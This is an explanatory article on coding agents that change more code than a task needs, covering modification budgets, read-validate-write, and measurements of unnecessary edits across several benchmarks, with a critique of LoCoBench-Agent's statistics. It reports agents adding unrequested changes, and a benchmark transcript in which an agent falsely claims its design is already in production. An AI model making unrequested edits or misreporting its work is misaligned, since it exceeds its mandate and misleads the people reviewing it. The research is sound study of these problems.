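# Modification budgets and read-validate-write patterns for limiting unnecessary edits by software agents

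## How coding agents change files, and when a change is unnecessary

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop on a software project, calling tools to read, search, edit and run code until it submits a result. It can change more than the task requires, a tendency called over-editing. For example, an agent asked to repair one function may also rename variables in it or rewrite a neighboring function.

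Two proposed remedies constrain how an agent edits. A modification budget limits how much the agent may change in one task, measured in files, lines or another unit. In read-validate-write, the agent reads the relevant code, checks its plan against that code, and only then edits. The opposite is editing to explore, in which the agent changes files to test a guess when it could have read the code first. The benchmark LoCoBench-Agent compared the two habits. Judging either remedy requires some idea of what an unnecessary change is, and following an agent through a small task helps show this.

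### One session, step by step

*What is agentic engineering?*, by the programmer Simon Willison, gives the definition he came to accept: "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The software that runs this loop is called the harness. The model only produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool, such as to search for a word, read a file, or replace certain lines. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the model's next input, and calls the model again. *How OpenAI Codex Works*, ByteByteGo's description of OpenAI's coding agent, says the harness also manages permissions and decides when the loop is done.

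*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) gives an invented example of what such a loop can leave behind. A user reports that the function parse_date stops with an error on an empty string, where it should return None, Python's value for "nothing". With the usual calls filled in, the session runs like this. The model asks to search for parse_date and then to read the file that contains it. It writes a short script that calls the function with an empty string, and the harness runs the script and sends back the error, confirming the bug. The agent then inserts a check on the type of the input, to test a guess about the cause, and a line that logs a value for debugging. The next edit fixes the bug, and the last renames a local variable. The agent deletes its script, runs the tests, which pass, and submits.

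What it submits is a patch: the difference between the files before the agent started and the files at the end. The script came and went, so it leaves no trace there. Four separate changes remain, namely the type check, the log line, the fix and the new variable name, where the human developer's fix adds two lines. Undo the agent's fix and the task's test fails. Undo any one of the other three and it still passes. On the measure that Goel and colleagues call necessity precision, the share of a patch's separate blocks that the tests need, this patch scores one in four. (The example overstates the debugging leftovers, which seldom survive into real patches that pass their tests.)

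A model may not follow an instruction such as "change as little as possible", but the harness stands between the model and the disk and can refuse a call outright. Agents also change files through shell commands, which a rule that watches only the edit tool will miss. Goel and colleagues ran into this problem when they replayed recorded sessions and had to reconstruct files that agents had written from the shell. Results from one harness also may not carry over to another. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, argues that in many applications the surrounding system matters as much as the model.

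### The two benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real issue, which is a bug report or request filed with the project. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent receives the issue text and the codebase before the fix. A grader applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass after the patch. A patch that passes both sets resolves the task, and an agent's resolve rate is the share of attempted tasks that it resolves. The 18 models that Goel and colleagues ran in one harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI, had resolve rates between 64.0% and 89.4%.

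Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI argued that test design and contamination (models having seen the tasks in training) now limit how well the benchmark measures the best models (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

DeepSWE is a newer benchmark with 113 longer tasks in Go, TypeScript, Python, Rust and JavaScript. The tasks involve adding new features, and an agent's patch contains about six times as many separate blocks of changes as on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE is therefore better for finding unnecessary edits in large changes, although its tests have much more to cover.

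A pass on either benchmark shows that the code works on the tested inputs, but it shows little about the rest of the patch. Wang and colleagues, cited by Goel and colleagues, found that many plausible patches behave differently from the developer's fix on inputs outside the tests. The resolve rate also does not measure patch size, so a patch that fixes a three-line bug by rewriting fifty lines counts the same as one that changes three.

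### Unnecessary compared with what?

Someone who calls an edit unnecessary has a reference in mind, and there are at least four in use.

The strictest test of whether a change is unnecessary compares the patch with the smallest known fix. If a researcher plants a bug by changing a "less than or equal" sign to a "less than" sign, the smallest fix is to put the old sign back, and a patch that also restructures the loop includes an unnecessary change. This test works well on single functions with planted bugs. In a real repository nobody knows the smallest fix, and finding it would mean searching through combinations of edits, whose number grows exponentially.

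The tests are an easier reference to use. If they still pass after one block of the patch is undone, that block was unneeded, as with the renamed variable in parse_date. This judgment is only as reliable as the check behind it, which the literature calls the oracle. Maintainers may want a guard against malformed input, but it will count as unneeded if no test supplies such input. The procedure can also misjudge blocks that do the same job. If two guards each catch the empty string, removing either one alone causes no failure, so both look unneeded, although the patch must keep one.

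A third way is to compare the agent's change with the developer patch, the change that human maintainers made for the same task. If the maintainers only added two lines to parse_date and the agent also altered a date-formatting helper, the change to the helper is excess by this standard. However, developers tidy up code as they work, and Goel and colleagues found that developer patches, too, contained code the tests did not need. An agent's solution can also differ from the developers' and be just as good.

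Another standard for whether a change is necessary is what the user asked for. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (May 2026) isolates this standard by including issues that the existing code already resolves. The correct patch for these issues is empty, so any meaningful change to the code is unnecessary, however tidy it is. Most requests are less clear-cut because people leave a good deal unsaid, and somebody has to judge whether a given edit falls within the request.

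The same lines can be necessary by one of these references and unnecessary by another. The most common case is a new regression test, which will fail if the bug ever comes back. SWE-bench's grader resets the test files before it runs, so a test that the agent added cannot affect the result and is unnecessary by the second reference, whatever its quality. The user may well want the test, since many projects expect one with every fix. Goel and colleagues therefore report test edits separately from code edits. This changes the results considerably, because tests make up 61% of the extra edits they counted on SWE-bench Verified.

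### What excess costs when the tests pass

The most direct effect of an unnecessary change is the extra time it takes to read. In most organisations a change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that another developer reads before it is merged into the project. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered the question, 47% said that at least half the time they encountered pull requests whose set of changes was too large. 60% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 13% said less often. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had also become more common for 47% of respondents and less common for 19%. One interviewee described code written for needs that may never arise, which prompts the comment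 "do we mean to do that?" Often the answer is no, and the project has gained extra code to maintain.

These are recollections from one company, whereas *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records covering 802 developers at a mid-sized firm whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests with the company's AI label changed about 56% more lines than others, with medians of 66 and 41. The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, which is evidence against obvious damage from the extra volume. Much of the growth was also real work, as the added pull requests leaned towards features and bug fixes. Neither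 study distinguishes large changes from unnecessary ones.

The effort of reading a change is wasted when the change turns out to be wrong. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that fixes reviewers rejected as inadequate had a median of 103 changed lines, and someone might have had to read every changed line to find out that a fix was inadequate.

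Unintended behaviour is the less visible risk. Goel and colleagues took 3,559 blocks of agent code that the SWE-bench Verified tests did not need and had a language model write small scripts to run the code with and without each block. The program behaved differently in 89% of cases, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to those in the issue. Some of these differences were improvements that the developers had also made, but a reviewer cannot know that beforehand and so has to check every block.

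Larger changes are also less likely to be merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and Pathak, 2026) studied about 33,000 GitHub pull requests from five agents and found that the unmerged ones tended to be larger, touch more files and fail the project's automated checks more often. Size may not be the cause, because hard tasks produce both large patches and failures. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues in which the chance of merging fell with size for every agent. Reviewers rarely give size as their reason for rejecting a change. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) examined the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests and recorded "too large" as the main reason for 1.5% of those from agents and none of those from people. This is weak evidence either way, because 67.9% of the whole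 sample had closed without a stated reason.

Some practitioners think the concern with size is out of date. The engineering team at Rootly, a software company, told InfoQ (2026) that "the size of the diff stopped being the useful signal" and that what matters is the blast radius, meaning how much a change can break. Rootly ships every significant feature behind a switch and turns it on for a few customers at a time. Willison (2026) makes the related point that reading every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change. Both points are fair for new features. Rootly's method is harder to apply to an unrequested edit to an existing function, because code outside the switch takes effect as soon as it ships.

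### What maintainers turned down

The best-known evidence that passing tests is not enough comes from *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a research note of 10 March 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, along with 47 of the original human patches. Nobody told them which patches came from a machine. They approved only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR used that figure as the ceiling and scaled the models' scores to it.

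After scaling to allow for maintainers' own inconsistency, their merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score; without the scaling, the gap was 35 points. Even with this allowance, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR does not read this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise. The models are also old, and METR warns that newer ones might perform differently.

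METR's note does not show how many rejections were for excess change, because excess had no category of its own. Maintainers chose among three main reasons. "Core functionality" meant that the patch failed to fix the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant that it touched unrelated code and caused breakage, which is the most harmful kind of excess. "Code quality" covered verbose code, poor style and departures from the project's standards. Maintainers would most likely have put an unneeded but harmless block in that last group, along with complaints about style. METR gives the share for each reason only in a chart. Simon Ritter, an engineer at the Java company Azul who looked at the results for LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), observed that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code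 that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for plain functional errors.

The study's set-up probably also understates how many unnecessary changes agents make. METR removed stray debugging files before the maintainers saw the patches, and told the maintainers to ignore their projects' testing requirements. The tasks were also small. The human patches in the sample changed about 17 lines on average, so agents had less opportunity to make unrelated changes than they would with a long feature request. The study is good evidence that maintainers want more than passing tests, but it doesn't show how often they objected to unnecessary code.

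## The benchmark that compared editing to explore with reading first

The names of the two working habits and the proposal to budget edits come from *LoCoBench-Agent*, a benchmark Salesforce AI Research released in November 2025. *LoCoBench-Agent* uses "modification-as-exploration" for editing to explore, in which an agent repeatedly changes files and runs tests, and "read-validate-write" for making the changes together and testing once. It concluded that read-validate-write is more efficient and that agents should have explicit limits on how much they modify.

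That conclusion may be right, but the benchmark is weak evidence for it. Its scores don't reflect whether the finished code works, and the statistical evidence against heavy editing is based on one model.

### Scenarios, tools and models

The benchmark takes all 8,000 of its scenarios from *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *LoCoBench* has 1,000 artificial software projects in ten programming languages, averaging about 49 files each, with eight tasks per project written by a language model. Some tasks call for code changes, such as adding a feature or restructuring code across several files. Others, such as explaining how a program works, could in principle need none. Unlike the issues in SWE-bench Verified, these tasks don't come from people who needed something fixed.

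In the original benchmark, a model received the relevant files at the start and answered once. The agent version gives the model eight tools, including file operations, text search and search by meaning, and limits each session to 50 turns or 60 minutes. The researchers ran six models on all 8,000 scenarios: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six now have successors.

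In one of the ten sessions that the researchers published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives a C program that forwards requests to other services and loads its routing settings only at startup. The task is to make the program reload them without a restart. The agent lists the files, reads six of them, and searches for threading code. After a user message with the instruction "implement improvements to demonstrate understanding", it writes three new files. After the next message, which begins "Continue implementing improvements", it writes two more, including a set of tests, which pass. It leaves the existing router.c and main.c unchanged and adds new versions beside them, named router_v2.c and main_with_hotreload.c.

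### How the benchmark scores a session

The benchmark grades each session with nine formulas, none of which counts passed tests. Five make up a comprehension score, which includes consistent naming across files and whether import statements point to existing code. One of the five, misleadingly named "execution success rate", multiplies the share of the eight tools that the agent used by the share of its tool calls that ran without an error. An agent can therefore score well on it and still submit broken code.

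The other four formulas make up the efficiency score. Two of them look for wasteful patterns in the code the agent wrote, such as nested loops (runtime efficiency) and needless copies of data (memory efficiency). The remaining two concern reading:

Information Coverage = relevant files read ÷ (files modified + 1)

Long-Range Dependency Resolution = modified files that the agent had read first ÷ all modified files

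A file is relevant if it depends on the code in question or resembles it in content. The second formula directly measures reading before editing. The benchmark converts each of the four efficiency results to 0.40 + 0.50 × the raw value, which is meant to keep them between 0.40 and 0.90, then averages the converted values.

"Efficiency" here therefore has little to do with money, time or computing. The researchers say heavy editing is wasteful partly because the model must carry a growing history and the agent repeatedly reads the same files. Their tool logs show long sessions of rereading files and repeating failed calls, which is a believable source of waste. But the formulas don't measure the length of the history or repeated reading, since they count a file once however often the agent opens it.

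### Results and recommendations

On the same scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro modified about four times as many files as GPT-5. The researchers attribute the difference to strategy. They suggest that a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) makes editing to explore possible because it can hold a long history of changes.

The totals of roughly 8,600 and 35,000 files cover 8,000 scenarios, which works out to 1.1 and 4.4 files per scenario. The table gives the published results and adds two calculated columns, one for files per scenario and one for the read-first share with the rescaling undone.

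| Model | Files modified | Files per scenario | Comprehension | Efficiency | Read-first score | Read-first share, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34,988 | 4.4 | 0.744 | 0.600 | 0.466 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12,033 | 1.5 | 0.734 | 0.633 | 0.463 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11,932 | 1.5 | 0.709 | 0.624 | 0.415 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 11,115 | 1.4 | 0.721 | 0.631 | 0.433 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10,029 | 1.3 | 0.723 | 0.621 | 0.455 | 11% |
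| GPT-5 | 8,583 | 1.1 | 0.726 | 0.604 | 0.521 | 24% |

The researchers report a correlation of −0.68 between the number of files modified and efficiency, where −1 would be an exact straight-line decrease and 0 would be no linear relationship. They also estimate that editing in small exploratory steps raises comprehension by 1–2% but lowers efficiency by 5–6%.

They draw four recommendations from this:

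- explicit modification budgets, matched to an estimate of how complex the task is
- checks that stop an agent from modifying code before it has read and verified what that code depends on
- separate phases for exploring and for editing, with all the edits made together
- an estimate of what a modification will cost in efficiency before the agent commits to it

For models that edit heavily, the paper proposes a switch to read-validate-write and a budget that would cut the total from 35,000 edited files to 15,000, or from 4.4 per scenario to 1.9. It leaves open how to design such a cap, including what should happen when an agent reaches it with the task unfinished.

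### One model carries the correlation

Five of the six models modified between 8,583 and 12,033 files. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was far outside that range, so it strongly affects any line fitted to the results.

The researchers don't give a sample size for their correlation of −0.68. If they used one data point for each of the six models, the p-value is about 0.14, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would appear about one time in seven if the two quantities were unrelated. The published totals give a somewhat weaker correlation of −0.58, with a p-value of about 0.23. The researchers may have used more points, such as one for each model at each difficulty level, but those would still come from only six models.

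Leaving out Gemini reverses the result. Among the other five models the correlation is +0.89, so models that modified more files tended to have higher efficiency scores. Five points are far too few to show that editing more files is good for an agent, but the reversal shows how much the negative correlation depends on one model. GPT-5 fits the researchers' account especially poorly, because it modified the fewest files but had the second-lowest efficiency.

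The estimate of a 1–2% gain against a 5–6% loss seems to have the same weakness. It fits a comparison of Gemini with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Gemini scored 1.5% higher on comprehension and 5.3% lower on efficiency. But Gemini scored 2.5% higher on comprehension and only 0.7% lower on efficiency than GPT-5, which modified a quarter as many files.

About two thirds of the gap between Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from memory efficiency and another fifth from runtime efficiency, which both describe the style of the generated code. Information Coverage accounts for most of the rest. Reading and the number of files have little to do with the gap, and Gemini did very slightly better on reading first. A limit on modified files seems unlikely to make an agent write code that copies less data.

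### The stated slope cannot be right

The researchers also write that every additional 1,000 files modified lowers efficiency by 0.015 points, so going from 10,000 files to 35,000 lowers it by 0.375.

The highest and lowest efficiency scores in the table differ by only 0.034, or 0.042 when the results are split by difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4 modified about 10,000 files and scored 0.621. A loss of 0.375 would lower that score to about 0.25, below the scale's minimum of 0.40. Gemini modified 35,000 files and scored 0.600.

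A straight line fitted to the six published totals falls by about 0.0008 per 1,000 files, or 0.02 over the full range. The stated slope is roughly 18 times as steep. A misplaced decimal point could explain most of the difference, since a slope of 0.0015 per 1,000 files would give a loss of 0.0375 over that range. On the fitted line, the proposed cut from 35,000 files to 15,000 would raise Gemini's efficiency by about 0.016, and only if the number of files is what lowers the score.

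### Part of the link is built into the score

Information Coverage divides by the number of modified files plus one, so modifying more files lowers the score even when the agent reads just as carefully. Suppose two agents read the same two relevant files and make the same one-file fix, but the second also adds a regression test, a changelog and a page of documentation, each as a separate file. The first agent's Information Coverage is 2 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1, and the second's is 2 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.4.

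Rescaling turns these values into 0.90 and 0.60. Information Coverage makes up a quarter of the efficiency score, so this difference alone puts the second agent 0.075 behind, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models in the study. (The formula also has no upper limit. An agent that reads ten relevant files and modifies one gets a raw value of 5, so the real calculation presumably includes a cap that the formula leaves out.)

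The researchers list this larger denominator as one way modifications reduce efficiency, but it comes from their formula and would appear even if extra edits did not hinder the agent. Averages cannot show how much it contributed to the −0.68. It was probably not the main cause, because the six models' Information Coverage scores correlate at only −0.33 with the number of files they modified.

The designers were trying to remove the influence of file counts. They had noticed that many metrics reward an agent for modifying more files, and Salesforce AI Research says its nine replacement metrics are free of that bias. It cites a weak correlation of 0.23 between files modified and comprehension, but the published totals for the six models give a correlation of 0.71. Gemini again contributes a lot to the higher figure, since it modified the most files and scored highest on comprehension.

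### Did the heaviest editor read less?

Gemini has the second-highest score for reading first, behind GPT-5 and just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its score should have been low if it was editing where other models would have read.

The rescaling makes all of these scores look better than they are. Undoing it shows that the models read between 3% and 24% of the files before modifying them, whereas the rescaled scores, which lie between 0.415 and 0.521, could be misread as about half. The researchers describe models that score above 0.50 as having systematic habits of checking before they write. Only GPT-5 scored above 0.50, and by this calculation it had read about one in four of the files it modified.

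New files are a likely reason for such low shares. An agent cannot read a file that doesn't exist yet, and the formula makes no exception for files the agent creates. In the C session described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read six files, analysed them and then wrote five new ones. If new files count as modified, its read-first share is zero out of five, the same as for an agent that had read nothing. If they don't count, the session has no modified files and the share is undefined. Either way, the metric doesn't show that the session followed read-validate-write quite closely.

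The published sessions don't show editing to explore either. Three of the ten are Gemini's, and in each one the agent reads and searches, then writes, then runs tests. One of them also shows how a task can require many modifications. It asks for a Java data pipeline with twelve built-in components to accept interchangeable ones, and Gemini rewrites all twelve. The transcript doesn't list any of the twelve among the files Gemini read, so it may have skipped a step that a read-before-write check would have enforced. But a low cap on modified files would have blocked the task itself. (These transcripts need some caution as evidence. The Java session ends with the claim that the new design is in production and has already attracted three plugins from outside contributors, which could not have happened inside the benchmark's isolated environment.)

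User requests may have increased the counts. In the C session, two user messages in a row asked for improvements, and the agent wrote new files after each. Gemini's sessions averaged 19.4 turns, while the other models' averages ranged from 9.8 to 14.4. A longer session can include more of these requests, so users may have asked for some of Gemini's extra files.

### No test results and no experiment

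A count of modified files doesn't show how many modifications were unnecessary, and the benchmark doesn't check the agents' files against a test suite, a developer patch or the user's request. An agent that modifies one file when the task needs three looks disciplined in this data, although its work is incomplete. GPT-5's average of 1.1 files per scenario could reflect careful editing, unfinished work or both.

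The parent benchmark had a score for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but in the results Qiu and colleagues published, 11 of the 13 models scored exactly 0.200 on it and the other two scored 0.199. Models of such different strength are unlikely to perform almost identically, so the score probably wasn't measuring whether their code worked. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) more usefully examines the scope of patches together with whether a benchmark accepts them. It cautions that even this doesn't replace evidence about maintainability or developers' effort.

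The Salesforce researchers write that the correlation holds after controlling for task complexity, "confirming causality". Controlling for the task cannot establish causality. All six models worked on the same 8,000 scenarios, so differences between the tasks could not explain why one model's total was four times another's. The models differ in several ways, including how they were trained, how long their sessions last and what sort of code they write, and any of these could affect both the number of files and the efficiency score.

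The researchers did not test the recommended modification budget or read-before-write check, so their figure of 15,000 files is a projection. Testing either one would require running the same model on the same tasks with and without it, then comparing how many tasks the model completes and how much unneeded code it leaves. Goel and colleagues later found that debugging steps wrote almost none of the unneeded code in the patches they traced, which also casts doubt on exploration as the main source of excess.

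Salesforce does not appear to have revised the analysis. The project's GitHub page shows no releases and still describes the metrics as free of file-count bias. *Beyond 100K Tokens*, Salesforce AI Research's summary for businesses, repeats the 5–6% efficiency figure but attributes it to agents that search for the relevant parts of a codebase before reading them. It doesn't mention modification budgets.

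## How unneeded edits are measured, and how many agents leave

When coding agents solve a SWE-bench Verified task, they typically change more than twice as many lines as the developers did. Most of the extra lines are tests, and agents change slightly fewer lines of non-test code than developers. Whether agents are found to leave more unneeded code than developers depends on how strictly the researcher checks each block.

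Researchers have compared a patch's size with that of the developer's patch, measured its distance from a smallest fix known in advance, and removed pieces of it to see whether the tests still pass. These methods give different results for the same agents.

### Size compared with the developer patch

Size is the cheapest measure because it needs only the two patches. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, use three counts:

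- Total changes = lines added + lines deleted
- Net changes = lines added − lines deleted
- Edited files = files the patch modifies

A rewritten line counts as one deletion and one addition, so an agent that rewrites ten lines in place has 20 total changes and a net change of zero. For each solved task, Luo and colleagues divide the agent's figure by the developer patch's, then average these ratios and subtract 100%. A result of +100% means the agent's figure is, on average, twice the developer's.

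All 28 repair systems measured from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of November 2025 made more total changes than the developers. The median system made 122% more total changes and 81% more net changes, and edited 13% more files. The typical patch also raised cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, by 44% more than the developer patch did.

Patch size varied widely between systems. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, produced patches 18% larger than the developers', while a system from Z.ai produced patches 15,143% larger, or about 150 times the developers' size. Luo and colleagues checked the patches by hand and found that 320 of Z.ai's 341 successful ones included edits to tests or to scripts for reproducing the bug. The four systems above +1,000% all had such edits in at least 79% of their solved tasks.

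A few leftover files can produce numbers like these. Suppose the developers change two lines in each of ten tasks. An agent also changes two lines in each, but in one task it leaves behind a 40-line script. That task has a ratio of 42 ÷ 2 = 21 and the other nine have a ratio of 1, so the average is 3 and the agent scores +200%.

The comparison is also unfair to agents that write tests. SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their fix, so comparing an agent's whole patch with the stored fix counts the agent's tests as extra and leaves out the developers' tests. This biases the overall size ratio that Goel and colleagues report, and probably the figures from Luo and colleagues too.

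Even a fair comparison between the size of an agent's edit and the developer's can't show which lines the task needed. An agent may need six lines where the developer, who knew of an existing helper function, needed two. Another agent may match the developer's two lines with a one-line fix and a pointless one-line rename.

### Distance from a known smallest fix

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in the reference solutions to 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks with tests. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew the smallest fix for each. They made one or two small changes to each solution, such as shifting a list index by one or swapping a plus for a minus, and kept the program only if it then failed its tests. The functions averaged about ten lines, and half the repairs required changing a single token (one name, keyword, operator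 or punctuation mark).

Their score is the excess edit distance:

Excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version)

Here d is the Levenshtein distance between two versions divided by the token count of the longer one. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one version into the other. If a function of 100 tokens has one wrong token, the smallest fix has a d of 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. A model that corrects that token and also replaces 19 others has a d of 20 ÷ 100 = 0.20, so its excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

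That is close to the average Zhu and colleagues found. Across 50 model settings, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, the mean excess among passing repairs was 0.195. The lowest was 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 and the highest was 0.44 for GPT-5, both with reasoning on. GPT-5 made larger edits but repaired fewer of the programs, 71% compared with 91% for Opus 4.6.

In one of the tasks, a one-line change corrects an off-by-one error and passes all five tests. But GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversions, handling for missing values and a step that resampled a curve. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

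GPT-5.5 classified the 530 passing repairs from five models whose excess was 0.5 or more, and a repair could fall into several groups. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task from scratch when a local repair would have been enough. Another 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects, and 24% added features such as extra plot elements. Most of these changes are substantive, so a formatting tool could not clean them up.

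The score agrees well with human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In 95% of the pairs with a clear majority, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review.

Its main weakness is that a bug can have more than one good fix. In a separate check of 100 high-excess repairs, an annotator found 79 with unnecessary edits, 17 that were valid alternative fixes and therefore false alarms, and 4 that were unclear.

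The wording of the request may also have raised the scores. It ended "Fix and complete my function", and a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add things. Asking the models to keep as much of the original as possible lowered the average excess. The results also may not describe an agent working in a repository, because these models answered once, about one short function, with no tools and no surrounding project.

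### Scoring several planted bugs at once

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs, but counts lines and gives credit for partial repairs. In its main set, language models inserted one-line bugs into existing solutions, up to four per program and at least three lines apart so that the repairs would not interfere with each other. It has two scores:

Edit precision = edited lines that count as needed ÷ all edited lines

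Bug recall = bugs repaired ÷ bugs planted

The scoring program matches the model's edits to the planted bugs. For each bug, it combines the matching edit with the reference fixes for all the other bugs and runs the tests. If they pass, the bug counts as repaired. The program then looks for the smallest continuous piece of the edit that still passes. The number of lines that count as needed for bug i is

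min(mᵢ, rᵢ + ε)

where mᵢ is the length of that smallest piece, rᵢ is the length of the reference fix, and ε is a tolerance of two lines in the main set.

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and the model edits ten lines. It fixes the first bug with one line, rewrites five lines around the second bug though two of them are enough to fix it, and changes four correct lines elsewhere. Precision is (1 + 2) ÷ 10 = 30%, and recall is 2 ÷ 2 = 100%.

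Although the prompt asked every model for minimal edits, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of only 39.7%, with 76.1% of its programs passing the tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had a precision of 45.0% and a pass rate of 79.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 71.8%, but its pass rate of 75.7% was about the same as GPT-5.1-Codex's, so pass rates alone would not have shown the difference in precision.

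The lowest figures come from a deliberately hard set of programs, from which the researchers removed 1,838 that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. When those programs are included, the figures rise to 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 56.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

Newer models have higher precision. On a second set of 484 programs with longer bugs, almost half of them in files from real repositories, GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, compared with 37.1% for GPT-5.1-Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 77.8%.

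The published scores also show a flaw in the matching. A program that passes every test should have all its planted bugs repaired, so average recall should be at least as high as the pass rate. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking has an average recall of 71.2% and a pass rate of 79.0%. The matching misses some working repairs because they look too different from the reference, so their lines aren't counted as correct in the precision score either.

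When the researchers inspected passing programs with imperfect recall, they attributed 70% to over-editing or restructuring and 20% to a different fix that was just as small. In the other 10%, the planted bugs had affected each other. Low precision therefore mostly reflects real over-editing, though legitimate alternative fixes also lower the score somewhat.

### Removing one block at a time

The survey *Program Repair* (2022) describes DirectFix, a tool that searches for the smallest repair by turning the program into a constraint problem. This method is impractical for a whole repository.

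A patch is globally minimal if no other acceptable patch has fewer blocks. Goel and colleagues use a weaker standard, 1-minimality, which takes only one test run per block to check. A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single block makes the tests fail. The term comes from delta debugging, a technique for shrinking an input that makes a program fail.

A 1-minimal patch can still be much larger than necessary. Suppose an agent fixes parse_date by adding a new 40-line function in one block and a call to it in another. The tests fail if either block is removed, so the patch is 1-minimal, even though the developer's two-line fix would have been enough.

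Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, works on runs that solved the task:

1. Replay the agent's edits on the original files, recording which step last wrote or deleted each line. Discard the run if the result differs from the submitted patch.
2. Split the patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, joining two blocks if at most one unchanged line separates them. A new or deleted file is one block.
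3. Trace each block to the latest step that wrote or deleted one of its lines, and label the purpose of that step.
4. Classify each block as code, test, documentation, configuration, or comments and formatting.
5. Undo one block, leave the others in place, and run the task's tests. Repeat this for every block.

The score n(u) for a block u is 1 if the tests fail without it and 0 if they still pass. Then:

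Necessity precision = sum of n(u) over all blocks ÷ number of blocks

The parse_date patch scores 0.25 because one of its four blocks is needed. For most comparisons, Goel and colleagues calculate the same share using only code blocks, a measure called code necessity here.

Undoing each block separately can overcount needed edits as well as undercount them. If an agent renames a function in one block and updates the only call to it in another, undoing either block alone breaks the program. Both blocks count as needed, although the agent could have kept the old name. All of a long block also counts as needed even if the tests depend on only one of its lines.

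Patches with a single code block automatically score 1 for code necessity, because undoing that block restores the original bug. Half of the developer patches are of this kind. When Goel and colleagues counted only patches with several code blocks, the average score fell to 0.729 for developers and about 0.75 for agents.

### What the patches contained

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models (6,728 on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE). On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' fix. The ratio was 1.09 excluding test files and 0.86 for code blocks alone.

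Average code necessity on SWE-bench Verified was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. By this measure, eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, four showed no significant difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. On DeepSWE, the average was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, and no model was significantly better than the developers.

The table shows six of the models. The "all blocks" column counts every block, including tests.

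| Source of the patches | Code lines relative to developers | Necessity, all blocks | Code necessity, SWE-bench Verified | Code necessity, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1.00 | n/a | 0.864 | 0.785 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.74 | 0.463 | 0.946 | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.821 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.451 | 0.900 | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.85 | 0.279 | 0.889 | 0.749 |
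| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.84 | 0.273 | 0.887 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.32 | 0.339 | 0.765 | 0.748 |

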